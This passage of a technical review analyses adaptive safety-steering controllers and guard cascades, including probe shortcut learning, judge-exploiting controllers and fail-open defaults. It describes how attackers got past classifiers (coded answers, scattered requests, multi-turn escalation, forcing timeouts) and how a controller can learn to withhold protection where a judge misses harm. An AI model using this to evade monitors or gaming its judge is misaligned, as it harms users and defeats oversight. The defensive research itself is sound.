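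Training does change the weights, and once r differs between kinds of prompt, V·r differs too. But this would happen with any random V, so the patterns don't show that the controller steers most strongly at the layers where steering works best. V could not have learned from the loss that steering layer 5 causes more refusals than steering layer 25.

The ablation result is harder to dismiss. Fixing every layer weight at 0.5 lowered the refusal rate on ToxicChat by about 21 percentage points, nearly as much as halving the strength of the full controller, which lowered the rate from 93.0% to 68.7%. The effect is surprisingly large, because lowering a weight from 0.65 to 0.5 removes only 23% of the push at that layer, and layers with weights below 0.5 get a stronger push. Perhaps the weights vary more from prompt to prompt than the reported range suggests, or refusal depends on a few layers that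 happened to get high weights. The ablation is good evidence that uneven weights helped this particular controller, but it doesn't show whether training produced the useful unevenness.

Re-initialising the layer-weight head would show whether anything selected its weights. A tester would keep the trained hidden layer and u, redraw V and b from their initial distribution, and measure the refusal rate on ToxicChat, repeating this perhaps twenty times. If the equations describe the code, the original head is also a random draw, so its 93.0% should not stand out from the twenty results. If it is well above nearly all of them, something selected the weights, such as an unpublished loss term or a choice of the best of several training runs.

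Shuffling the weights can show whether a result depends on which layers are steered or on matching the weights to each prompt. Swapping weights between layers within a prompt keeps the total steering strength but applies it to the wrong layers. If whole sets of weights are swapped between prompts instead, each layer keeps its average weight, but the weights no longer depend on the input. The easiest check is to compare saved copies of V from before and after training. To learn useful layer weights, a builder has to include their effect in the loss, for example by running the steered model during training and scoring its answers.

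### Labels that differ in more than harm

The part of the controller that does learn, s, can reach a low loss by recognising the source of a prompt, without representing harm at all. Its harmful training prompts come from HH-RLHF, where people wrote them in conversation with a chatbot. Its benign prompts come from Alpaca, and a language model generated most of them as tidy instructions.

Probes can easily learn the wording of their training data instead of harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on model activations, using one benign and one malicious dataset for each. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but a Naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95% on the same task. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions recognised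 only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, another standard dataset. A strength controller with the same fault would fail to strengthen the intervention on the harmful prompts it missed.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned prompts were benign, but a Llama probe that had scored 99.5% on the original prompts classified only 20.6% of the cleaned ones correctly. After GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to 96.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probe relied on the phrasing of instructions. The low accuracy on the cleaned prompts supports this well, but the higher accuracy on the paraphrases is weaker evidence, because a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as benign would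 also score well on them.

A builder can repeat these tests on a controller by recording s for the original, cleaned and paraphrased versions of each prompt. It also helps to train a plain text classifier on the same examples as a baseline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports this comparison for 15 language models. One baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. On reworded prompts, it ranked harm better than Latent Guard, an established activation monitor, in every model when the monitor used activations from the end of the user's instruction.

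Mishra and colleagues also point out that a harm score may reflect whether the model is about to refuse rather than the content of the request. Activations from just before the answer caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's actual refusals at the same false-alarm rate, but this gain tracked the model's own refusal decision. Like the gate in *ALTSTEER*, a controller built on such a score would intervene least on the harmful requests that the model is most likely to answer.

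Their main test for this uses prompts that one model refuses and another answers. Scores that depend only on the request should rank these prompts the same way for both models, while scores that follow each model's own refusals will rank them differently. The test statistic is 0 for a score that is the same across models, and about 0.45 to 0.49 for a direct estimate of each model's chance of opening with a refusal.

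Better training data can remove some shortcuts in advance. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started from 161,430 harmful prompts and used a TF-IDF classifier to filter them against benign ones. Each round kept the half that the classifier separated least well, until the label could no longer be predicted from words alone. For its jailbreak data, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) places pairs of requests inside the same public jailbreak templates, so a probe has to represent the request itself and can't succeed by recognising the template.

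Benign test data need the same care. Hegazy and colleagues tested general helpfulness on AlpacaEval, whose instructions closely resemble the benign training prompts. The steered model's tie with the unsteered one therefore reveals little about how it handles harmless questions written in the style of the harmful ones. A stricter test would use the ToxicChat prompts that annotators labelled non-toxic, since these come from the same user traffic as the toxic ones. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) has the same weakness. It trains a guard model on 13,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data and 13,000 from AlpacaEval, then takes its benign test prompts from AlpacaEval as well.

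### When the judge misses harm

Scoring outcomes removes the need for prompt labels but creates an incentive to exploit the judge. Suppose that a designer trains a controller on

reward = helpfulness − c·(harm that the judge detects)

Suppose the intervention at full strength prevents the harm but lowers the helpfulness score by k, and the judge detects harm in an unsteered answer with probability q. The controller then earns more reward by withholding the intervention whenever the expected penalty for harm, q·c, is less than k.

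In an invented example, steering lowers the helpfulness reward by k = 0.3, and detected harm incurs a penalty of c = 1. For harmful requests in English, the judge detects 90% of the harm, so the expected penalty of 0.9 exceeds 0.3 and the controller learns to steer. For the same requests in a language that the judge handles badly, it detects 10%, so the expected penalty is 0.1 and the controller learns not to steer. This requires neither a representation of the judge nor intent, because training lowers the strength wherever steering loses more reward than it saves. Raising c to 10 would fix this case, but no penalty is large enough where the detection rate q is zero. The incentive to withhold steering grows if the helpfulness score also rewards detailed answers to harmful requests, because this increases k. Base models can over-optimise a flawed reward in the same way, but here the result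 is that protection is missing where the judge can't detect its absence.

The formula in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* would produce the same gap without any training if a designer used a safety judge's score as the reward. If the judge's average score for the unsteered answers, μ_c(0), is at least the passing threshold τ, the smallest sufficient strength is zero and the formula applies no steering. This is what the designer wants if the judge is right, but it also leaves unsafe answers unsteered if the judge has scored them too highly.

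Testing a controller with the same judge that trained it does not reveal whether it learned to exploit the judge's errors. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) used a refusal classifier both to reward a controller in training and to score it on HarmBench. Refusals rose from 41.46% to 49.12%, and they acknowledge that part of the gain may come from optimisation against the classifier. They also generated only 32 tokens per answer, too few to catch an answer that opens with a refusal and complies later. An audit should use a different judge, preferably one with different training data. People should also read a sample of the answers that received almost no steering, since this kind of controller's undetected failures would be among them.

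### Whether varying the strength helps

Even a well-chosen objective doesn't guarantee that an adaptive controller beats a simple one. Control Reinforcement Learning is a cautionary example. At each generated token, its policy network chooses one of about 16,000 features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into interpretable parts), and the system adds that feature's direction to the activation at a fixed strength. Cho and colleagues replaced the fixed strength with three adaptive rules and tested them on HarmBench and on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems.

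| Strength rule | HarmBench refusals (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, averaged over the dataset | 49.75 | 55.65 |
| Proportional to the size of the activation | 45.00 | 41.39 |
| Equal to the feature's natural activation | 41.79 | 40.33 |
| Proportional to the critic's estimate | 43.93 | 41.47 |

All three rules did worse on both tests. In maths they fell about 13 points below the unsteered model, which scored 54.62%. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, because the policy had learned to pick features that work at the fixed strength and they changed the strength only afterwards. This is plausible, although they also found that fixed strengths from 10 to 100 changed accuracy on MMLU by only about three points. MMLU needs just one generated token, so small disturbances cannot build up as they do in a long calculation.

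The critic-gated rule may also be flawed because it sets the intervention's strength in proportion to the output of a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward. On HarmBench the reward is 1 for a refusal, so the intervention is strongest when a refusal already seems likely and weakest when the model seems about to comply. A safety controller should do roughly the opposite. The result is evidence against adding an adaptive rule to a system trained without one, but it doesn't show how well a controller would do if its designers trained it with varying strength from the start.

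The same experiments show why it matters to compare the learned policy with simple baselines. Amplifying a random feature achieved about half of the learned policy's gain in refusals on HarmBench, raising them to 45.35%. Always amplifying the most active feature raised them to 48.03%, only 1.09 points below the full method, whose results had a standard deviation of 1.59 points across three training runs.

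Choosing at random when to steer also works well. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each generated token with probability p, regardless of its content. With p = 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, they kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering every token. A learned gate that steers half the tokens and keeps 95% of the effect would therefore do no better than random selection on this task. They did not test a learned gate, but they recommend random selection as a control for any selective method. Random selection is a weaker baseline for some other behaviours. When they steered Gemma-2 2B towards expressing fear, p = 0.5 produced less than half the effect of p = 0.9.

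For a controller that sets one strength per prompt, several baselines are easy to build from its own recorded strengths.

| Baseline | What it removes | What a tie with the controller would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The average strength on every prompt | All variation | Varying the strength gains nothing |
| Full strength on randomly chosen prompts, with the same average | Any link to the input | The controller chooses no better than chance |
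| Recorded strengths shuffled among harmful prompts, and separately among harmless ones | Differences within each group | A simple gate would do as well |
| A gate driven by a text classifier with the same training examples | Access to activations | The activations add nothing beyond the words |

The constant and the random gate are both necessary because models often start refusing abruptly as the intervention gets stronger. If a model starts refusing at a strength of 0.6, a constant 0.5 has no effect, while a gate that applies full strength half the time stops half the harmful answers. If the model starts refusing at 0.4, the constant stops all of them and the gate still stops half.

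The choice of prompts used to compute the average also matters. On a test set that is half harmful, a perfect on–off controller has an average strength of 0.5. On traffic that is 1% harmful, its average is 0.01, which is too weak a constant for a meaningful comparison. A tester should therefore also try a constant equal to the controller's average on harmful prompts alone, and compare how much the controller and the constant each reduce helpfulness.

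Finally, the averages should be calculated from the steering actually applied. Eshraghi and colleagues compared their per-token gate with an opening gate, which makes a single random choice for the first 64 tokens of a text. At a nominal p of 0.5 on Gemma-2 2B, the per-token gate reduced toxicity by 0.237 and the opening gate by 0.108. But the per-token gate had steered 49% of the tokens and the opening gate only 26%. When they raised the opening gate's p to 0.9, it steered 53% of the tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.232, so nearly all of the per-token gate's apparent advantage came from steering more tokens.

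## Choosing the response curve, the minimum strength and the default

A controller uses a response curve to turn a risk score into an intervention strength, so two controllers that compute the same score for a prompt can apply different strengths. The choice of curve matters most for scores that never occurred in training, because nobody has fitted or checked the curve there.

### Scores outside the training range

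As an invented example, suppose a probe's raw score z ranges from −3 for clearly harmless training prompts to 3 for clearly harmful ones. A step curve gives full strength above zero and none below. A sigmoid gives a strength of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An affine curve is a straight line, here 0.5 + z/6, and a ReLU is the same line with negative values replaced by zero.

| Curve | z = −9 | z = −3 | z = 1 | z = 3 | z = 9 |
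|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Affine | −1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |

The ReLU and the affine curve are identical between −3 and 3, so testing on familiar data cannot distinguish them. If a harmful prompt in an unfamiliar form scores −9, all four curves fail open, but the affine curve does the most damage because its negative strength pushes the base model towards complying. If a harmless but odd prompt scores 9, the step and the sigmoid stay at about 1, while the ReLU and the affine curve apply twice the largest strength seen in training and may garble the answer.

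The sigmoid's flat ends are a mild safeguard, but they make it hard to tell from the strength how extreme a score is. A builder should therefore log the score z as well as the strength, and raise an alarm when z leaves the range seen in training.

AdaSteer's two linear formulas, as Zhao and colleagues write them, are unbounded in both directions. The upper and lower limits in their implementation are therefore a safety feature as well as a tuning choice.

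*RAPTOR* (2026) uses a rule called GCAV that computes the smallest sufficient push from the probe itself:

α = max(0, (g₀ − g(h)) / |w|)

Here g(h) is the probe's raw score, w its weights, and g₀ the score that corresponds to a target probability. For a refusal probe, a target of 90% gives g₀ = 2.2. If |w| is 2 and the activation scores −1.8, the push is 2. At a score of −20, the push is 11, so the rule needs a cap. If the probe mistakenly registers a strong refusal, the push is zero. The rule guarantees that the probe's score reaches the target, but not that the model refuses.

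A smooth curve also doesn't guarantee a smooth change in behaviour. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers by scaling part of the attention mechanism, but the shift in activations reached its maximum almost as soon as the scaling factor rose. Changing the number of steered layers instead gave gradual control. A builder who wants intermediate strengths should check that they produce intermediate effects.

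### Apple's gated adapters and the cost of a miss

We can roughly estimate the harm from a missed detection using the adapters that Krishna and colleagues built at Apple. Their base model for these tests was Zephyr-7B, which its developers had tuned to follow users' intentions without explicit safety training, so it has little protection of its own when the adapter is off. The system combines the two networks' scores as z_base + a(x)·(z_adapter − z_base). A classifier trained on about 30,000 labelled prompts sets a(x) to 0 for prompts it labels safe and, in the main results, to 1 for the rest. The design allows any function of the classifier's output, but the experiments used only a step function.

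Krishna and colleagues trained two adapters for this system on human preference data. One is a small side network that adds less than 1% to the computation. The other is a fine-tuned copy of the base model's last two layers, which adds about 6%. For comparison, they fine-tuned Zephyr itself for safety.

| System | Harm on StrongREJECT | Safe answers on JailbreakBench (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
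| Zephyr-7B, unprotected | 0.58 | 15 | 7.07 |
| Zephyr-7B, fine-tuned for safety | 0.04 | 66 | 6.37 |
| Last-layers adapter with gate | 0.11 | 55 | 7.07 |
| Side network with gate | 0.04 | 74 | 6.89 |

Without a gate, the last-layers adapter at full strength cut harm by 86%, to about 0.08, but kept only 92% of the MT-Bench score. The gate restored the whole score and raised harm to 0.11. That increase gives an estimate of the share m of harmful prompts that the gate missed. If a missed prompt causes the unprotected harm of 0.58 and a caught one causes 0.08, then

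0.58m + 0.08(1 − m) = 0.11

and m is 0.03/0.50, or 6%.

This estimate assumes that the missed prompts are of average severity, with and without the adapter, and that the whole increase comes from misses rather than from noise in the judge's scores. Rounding in the published figures alone means the missed share could be anywhere from about 4% to 7.5%. If each miss added only half the average harm, the share would be 12%. The side network used the same gate, so it provides a partial check. Its total harm was 0.04, so even if the prompts it caught caused no harm, at most 7% could have been missed, again assuming average severity.

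The harmful aims of the StrongREJECT prompts are fairly obvious, so the gate would probably miss more harmful prompts in a new language or under attack. If it missed 40% of them, harm would be 0.58 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.6, or about 0.28. If it recognised only 7.5%, like the Llama probe that failed on HarmBench, harm would be 0.54, almost as high as with no adapter.

Krishna and colleagues warn that a poor classifier could reduce overall safety, and they suggest replacing the step function with a smooth function of the classifier's score. A smooth function would help with near misses, since a prompt scored as 45% likely to be unsafe would get some protection instead of none. It would do almost nothing for a harmful prompt scored at 1%.

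### What a floor buys

A strength floor f protects even confident misses:

a(x) = max(f, a_controller(x))

Let H(a) be the average harm at constant strength a. With a step gate, total harm is m·H(f) + (1 − m)·H(1), so the floor reduces harm by m·(H(0) − H(f)). For the last-layers adapter, if half strength removes half as much harm as full strength, H(0.5) is 0.33. A floor of 0.5 then lowers harm only from 0.11 to about 0.095 at a 6% miss rate, but from 0.28 to 0.18 at a 40% miss rate.

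The minimum strength mainly harms responses to harmless traffic. Full strength lowers the MT-Bench score by 8%, so on the same assumption half strength lowers it by about 4%, and it does so in nearly every conversation. While the gate works well, that is a large loss for a small gain. The reason to set a minimum is to keep some protection if the gate stops working and nobody notices.

The assumption of proportional effects may be badly wrong. If a model abruptly starts refusing at a certain strength, a floor just below that strength would lower quality without preventing any harm. H(f) therefore has to be measured, with the floor applied to every prompt in the test. The test should also include harmless prompts, because constant strengths of 0.5 and 0.75 made the model increasingly prone to refuse in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, and a floor at those levels would bring the same problem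 back.

A floor must also come after the gate. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), which steers reasoning rather than safety, includes a minimum strength in its formula:

α = α_min + (1 − α_min)·(F(H) − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ))

F(H) is the percentile of the model's uncertainty, and F(τ) is the percentile at which the gate opens. If α_min is 0.3 and the gate opens at the 80th percentile, a step at the 90th percentile gets a strength of 0.65. A step at the 79th gets zero, because the formula applies only once the gate has opened. This suits the method's purpose, but in a safety controller, this kind of minimum would give no protection when the gate misses a prompt.

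Later operations can also reduce the strength below the floor. In WAS, Hegazy and colleagues multiply the scalar s by a weight for each layer, so a floor of 0.4 on s becomes 0.12 at a layer with weight 0.3. In AdaSteer, the compliance term can cancel the minimum steering that a floor on the refusal term provides. The floor should therefore apply to the net steering that reaches the activations.

### Constitutional adapters and their ReLU gates

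A recent experiment puts a learned gate inside the intervention and a separate strength setting outside it. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice transcripts based on Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. They trained small add-ons on these texts, which contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. One kind, the ReLU steer, changes every token's activation at every layer:

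h′ = h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·v

Training sets w, b and v, while an operator can change α at any time. The other kind, a LoRA, is a small change to the model's weights, and α scales that change without a gate.

A ReLU gate can close permanently during training. Once w·h + b is negative on every token, the gate's output is zero and so is the gradient that could reopen it. To prevent this, Lowet and Kurzeja started with every gate open, penalised any layer whose gate values summed to less than one over a document, and let a small artificial gradient through closed gates. These measures don't guarantee a minimum strength after training. A single active token can satisfy the penalty for a document of thousands of tokens, and a gate can still close on every token of an unfamiliar prompt.

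The researchers trained each add-on a second time on a control corpus about careful everyday work, with no ethical content, and subtracted the result to remove effects of style and format. The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. Against attacks that escalate over several turns, the constitutional add-ons raised the rate of successful defence by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted versions raised it by about 30, more than three times the gain from a refusal vector. The add-ons also remained effective when up to 65,536 tokens from a history of the horse came before an attack, whereas safety instructions at the start of the prompt lost their effect.

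The gated version, a subtracted ReLU steer, was less dependable than the subtracted LoRA. On jailbreak templates that tell the model to invert its own refusal, the steer improved defence by 12, 30 and 51 points in three training runs that differed only in random seed, while the LoRA improved it by 54 to 56 points each time. The two also intervene in different places, so the gate may not explain the difference, but the spread between seeds is a good reason to train a gated design several times before trusting one result.

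Subtraction creates a further risk for the gated version, because the two ReLU steers have separate gates. If the constitutional gate closes while the control gate stays open, only the negative of the control steer remains. Lowet and Kurzeja found that control steers alone, at a strength of −1, weakened the model's defences. They did not measure how often this combination of gates occurs, but a builder could easily log it.

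Experiments on the outer setting varied α for the subtracted add-ons over 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. As α rose, defence improved smoothly and willingness to answer harmless requests fell. The LoRA defended better than the refusal vector against multi-turn attacks at every strength tested, while the ReLU steer did so only from α = 1 upwards. At α = 1, refusals rose by 10 to 18 points on two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and coding and tool use suffered somewhat. Setting the minimum strength at 1 would therefore make the model much less useful, even though these are among the better-behaved interventions.

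### When more strength makes the model less safe

The trade-off in that sweep was orderly, but steering can also damage a base model's existing safety training. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors, 0.75 to 2 times as long as a typical activation, to the activations of several open models. According to the paper's version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, this raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

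The effect did not grow steadily with strength, because very strong steering made the answers incoherent, and the judge scored incoherent answers as safe. A builder using such a judge could mistake a broken model for a well-protected one.

These were large pushes in arbitrary directions, so they don't show that strengthening a good refusal vector usually backfires. But no estimated vector points exactly in the intended direction, and the unintended component grows in proportion to the strength.

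Vectors built for a purpose can have larger side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness or sycophancy, none of them explicitly about refusal. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The success rate tended to rise when the vector pointed against the model's refusal direction and to fall when it pointed along that direction. The overlap between the two directions accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the effect for five of the six models under one of the attacks.

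When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the effect on jailbreaks typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. In either case, a low overlap with the refusal direction is weak evidence that a vector is harmless.

In the two examples that Li and colleagues examined, the vector that made jailbreaks easier also reduced false refusals of harmless prompts, and the one that made jailbreaks harder increased false refusals.

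*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model to be more compliant also made it refuse fewer harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, and that steering it towards the JSON data format had a smaller effect of the same kind. This matters for controllers that include a push towards compliance, as AdaSteer does. A compliance vector doesn't distinguish harmless from harmful requests, so the controller has to do that through the coefficient it sets. If other teams steer the same model for tone or format, the safety tests need to run with their vectors switched on.

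The most useful strength can also depend on the type of harm. In *Palette* (2026), a method for relaxing safety limits for authorised users, response accuracy mostly rose up to a steering strength of 2.5. Above that, it fell for violence in both models tested but held steady or kept improving for hate and disinformation. Because a cap based on the average would hide these differences, it is safer to find the highest strength that still improves results in each category and set the cap at the lowest of these.

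*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* sets its step length to the distance between the activation and the nearer training average, and justifies this by calling the sphere of that radius a "trust region" where there are training data. This is convincing when the activation is close to the data, but when it is far away, most of the sphere may contain no data, so the step length still needs a fixed upper limit.

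### Changing the strength over time

A controller that updates with every token can switch back and forth in the middle of a sentence. The usual remedy is a moving average, for example

a_t = 0.8·a_(t−1) + 0.2·s_t

where s_t is the strength that the response curve gives for the current token. This suppresses brief false alarms, but it also delays real ones. If s_t jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the applied strength is only 0.49 after three tokens and passes 0.9 at the eleventh. By then the model may have begun a harmful answer.

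Letting the strength rise at once and fall slowly avoids the delay:

a_t = max(s_t, 0.8·a_(t−1))

After one token at full strength, the strength falls to about half over the next three tokens unless the score rises again. This gradual decline keeps isolated harmless words in a harmful passage from switching the protection off, but a false alarm also affects the tokens after it.

The same reasoning applies to whole conversations, where an attacker can approach a harmful request through a series of innocent ones. Lowet and Kurzeja propose that monitors watching a session or a user raise α after repeated jailbreak attempts or abuse, so that the model can stay helpful on benign requests instead of ending the conversation. Most users would then avoid the extra refusals. The proposal is plausible, but they tested neither such a monitor nor attacks optimised against the adapter itself. A builder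 would still have to decide how quickly α returns to normal, since a historian who asks one alarming question shouldn't face a stricter model for weeks.

### When the controller returns no usable answer

The system needs a default in case the controller crashes, times out or returns something that isn't a number. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, is designed to fail closed, as PolicyGuard is.

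Microsoft's documentation for the content filter in Azure AI Foundry describes the opposite choice. If the filter is down or too slow, the request "will still complete without content filtering". The response carries the normal success code, 200, and only an error message in a field for filter results shows that the filter did not run. An application that checks only the code will treat the unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

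Failing open keeps a service available, but it gives an attacker a reason to cause failures, perhaps with prompts long enough to make the controller time out. Failing closed removes that incentive, but it gives an attacker a reason to overload a shared controller, since that would block everybody's requests.

When a strength controller fails, it can fall back on a constant strength that the builder has tested, as a middle course between zero and full strength. For Apple's last-layers adapter, harm during an outage would be 0.58 at zero strength and about 0.08 at full strength, with an MT-Bench score 8% lower at full strength, so failing closed is clearly the better default. But failing closed with a refusal vector strong enough to make the model reject nearly every benign request would amount to shutting the service down. Too much steering can also weaken safety, so the fallback should never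 simply be the highest strength the software allows.

Unfamiliar prompts need a default too, even when the controller returns a normal-looking score. The gate by Dalili and colleagues, which weakens steering on such prompts, also comes in a simpler version, based on nearest neighbours, that plugs into existing steering methods. Anyone who attaches it to a refusal vector should reverse its effect. If u measures unfamiliarity from 0 to 1 and d is the tested default strength, one suitable rule is

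a = a_controller + u·max(0, d − a_controller)

If the controller sets a strength of 0.1, the default is 0.6 and u = 0.8, the resulting strength is 0.5. If the controller's strength is already above the default, it stays the same. This rule will probably lead to more refusals for people who write in rare languages or about specialised subjects, so over-refusal should be measured separately for those groups.

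No default helps when the controller is confidently wrong about a prompt that also looks familiar. Only protection that doesn't depend on the controller can limit the damage, such as a minimum strength or a base model that refuses robustly on its own. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* takes the second approach by training a model to represent safety redundantly, which substantially improved resistance to jailbreak prompts with moderate computational overhead.

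## Escalating in stages, as deployed services do

Commercial AI services usually choose among a few fixed levels of protection rather than varying it continuously: they answer normally, run a stricter check, pass the request to a weaker model, or refuse. A learned component still decides how much protection each request gets, so these services provide evidence from real traffic that small steering experiments lack. The main reason for working in stages is to save computation. Running a guard model as large as the base model on every request would double the computation, and nearly all of the increase would go to checking harmless requests.

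### The first stage sets a ceiling

In a cascade, the second stage checks only the requests that the first stage forwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first stage forwards 90% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those. The cascade then catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of harmful requests. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise the total above 90%, because it never receives the other 10%.

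A lower threshold in stage one raises this ceiling but uses more compute. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, stage one also forwards 5% of the harmless requests, and stage two wrongly blocks 0.5% of those.

| Invented setting | Stage-two checks | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | about 50,000 | 85.5 | 250 |
| Perfect stage two | about 50,000 | 90 | 0 |
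| Stage one forwards 98% of harmful and 15% of harmless requests | about 150,000 | 93.1 | 750 |

The 750 is probably too high, since the extra harmless requests look less suspicious and stage two should clear them more easily.

The 95% has to be the catch rate on the harmful requests that stage one forwards. If a team measures both stages separately on the same full test set, multiplying the two rates gives only a guess at the cascade's catch rate. Suppose stage one misses 10 of 100 harmful requests and stage two would miss 5. The cascade catches 90 if stage one also misses all of those 5, and 85 if it misses none of them. The team can only find the actual number by testing the whole cascade. In a strength controller, applying a minimum strength to every request would soften the limit that stage one's misses place on the whole system.

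### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues developed their cascade from three earlier systems, all built to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the prompt. An exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt, made both tricks harder but used 50% more compute.

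In the third system, a language model about one third the size of the main classifier screened all traffic first and forwarded about 10% to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but a newer main classifier would have cut it by a factor of 3 without a cascade, so staging contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

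Further reductions in compute therefore had to come from the first stage, which the production system replaces with a linear probe on the activations of the base model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights.

| System | Computation, relative to the oldest (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic (%) |
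|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

In a month of live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system refused 0.05%. Only about one escalation in 110 ended in a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive without causing many refusals.

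The robustness figures come from paid testers who tried to extract answers to eight weapons questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Testers found one in the production system, in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. If attempts are independent, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, a range that includes the measured rates of all three older systems. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty rules and half of the questions changed between tests. The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence that the cheapest system is also the most robust. Still, it is impressive that a guard with 3.5% of the old cost shows no sign of being worse.

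The second stage, a classifier built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't simply overrule the probe. For escalated exchanges, the system combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks above zero, the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −3. The weighted average is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, so the system blocks an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different errors. On recorded attacks, their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate language-model classifiers. Below the escalation threshold, however, the classifier doesn't affect the result, and the ceiling applies as before.

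Cunningham and colleagues also had to solve a training problem that affects any controller acting token by token. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same words, an ordinary loss pushes the score for those words towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. They weighted each token's loss by the exponential of its score, so that tokens the probe scores as harmless count for little. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, which worked better than no smoothing or much longer windows. More attacks succeeded when they made neither change than when they made either one.

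A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that combined both changes with activations from all layers let harmful answers through in about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attack attempts. It performed nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Some of the attempts would have failed even without a guard, so the 1.4% is not a miss rate.

The first stage can also screen for something broader than harm. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-tier biology filter at OpenAI whose first tier checks only whether the content is about biology. Attackers may find it harder to hide the topic than their intention, so the best possible filter of this kind could catch more attacks than one that screens for harm. However, it also sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the second tier.

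### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini. In their cascade, the probe settles the clear cases in both directions and defers only the uncertain ones to a language model. With p for the probe's score and two thresholds τ₁ < τ₂, the rule is

- p ≤ τ₁: let the request pass
- τ₁ < p < τ₂: use the language model's verdict
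- p ≥ τ₂: flag the request

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of harmful requests score above τ₂, 50% fall between the two thresholds, and the language model catches 95% of those in between. The cascade then catches 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.95 = 87.5% of harmful requests. It still can't catch more than 90%, but a weak second stage now lowers the catch rate less. However, when the probe wrongly scores a harmless request above τ₂, nothing corrects the error, whereas Anthropic's second stage has a chance to.

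| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary coding traffic (%) | False alarms on harmless security questions (%) | Short attacks missed (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 3.71 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 2.64 |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 6.18 |

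The weighted error also covers harder test sets, including long prompts and jailbreaks. The selected probe missed no more short attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much, but it raised about twice as many false alarms on ordinary traffic.

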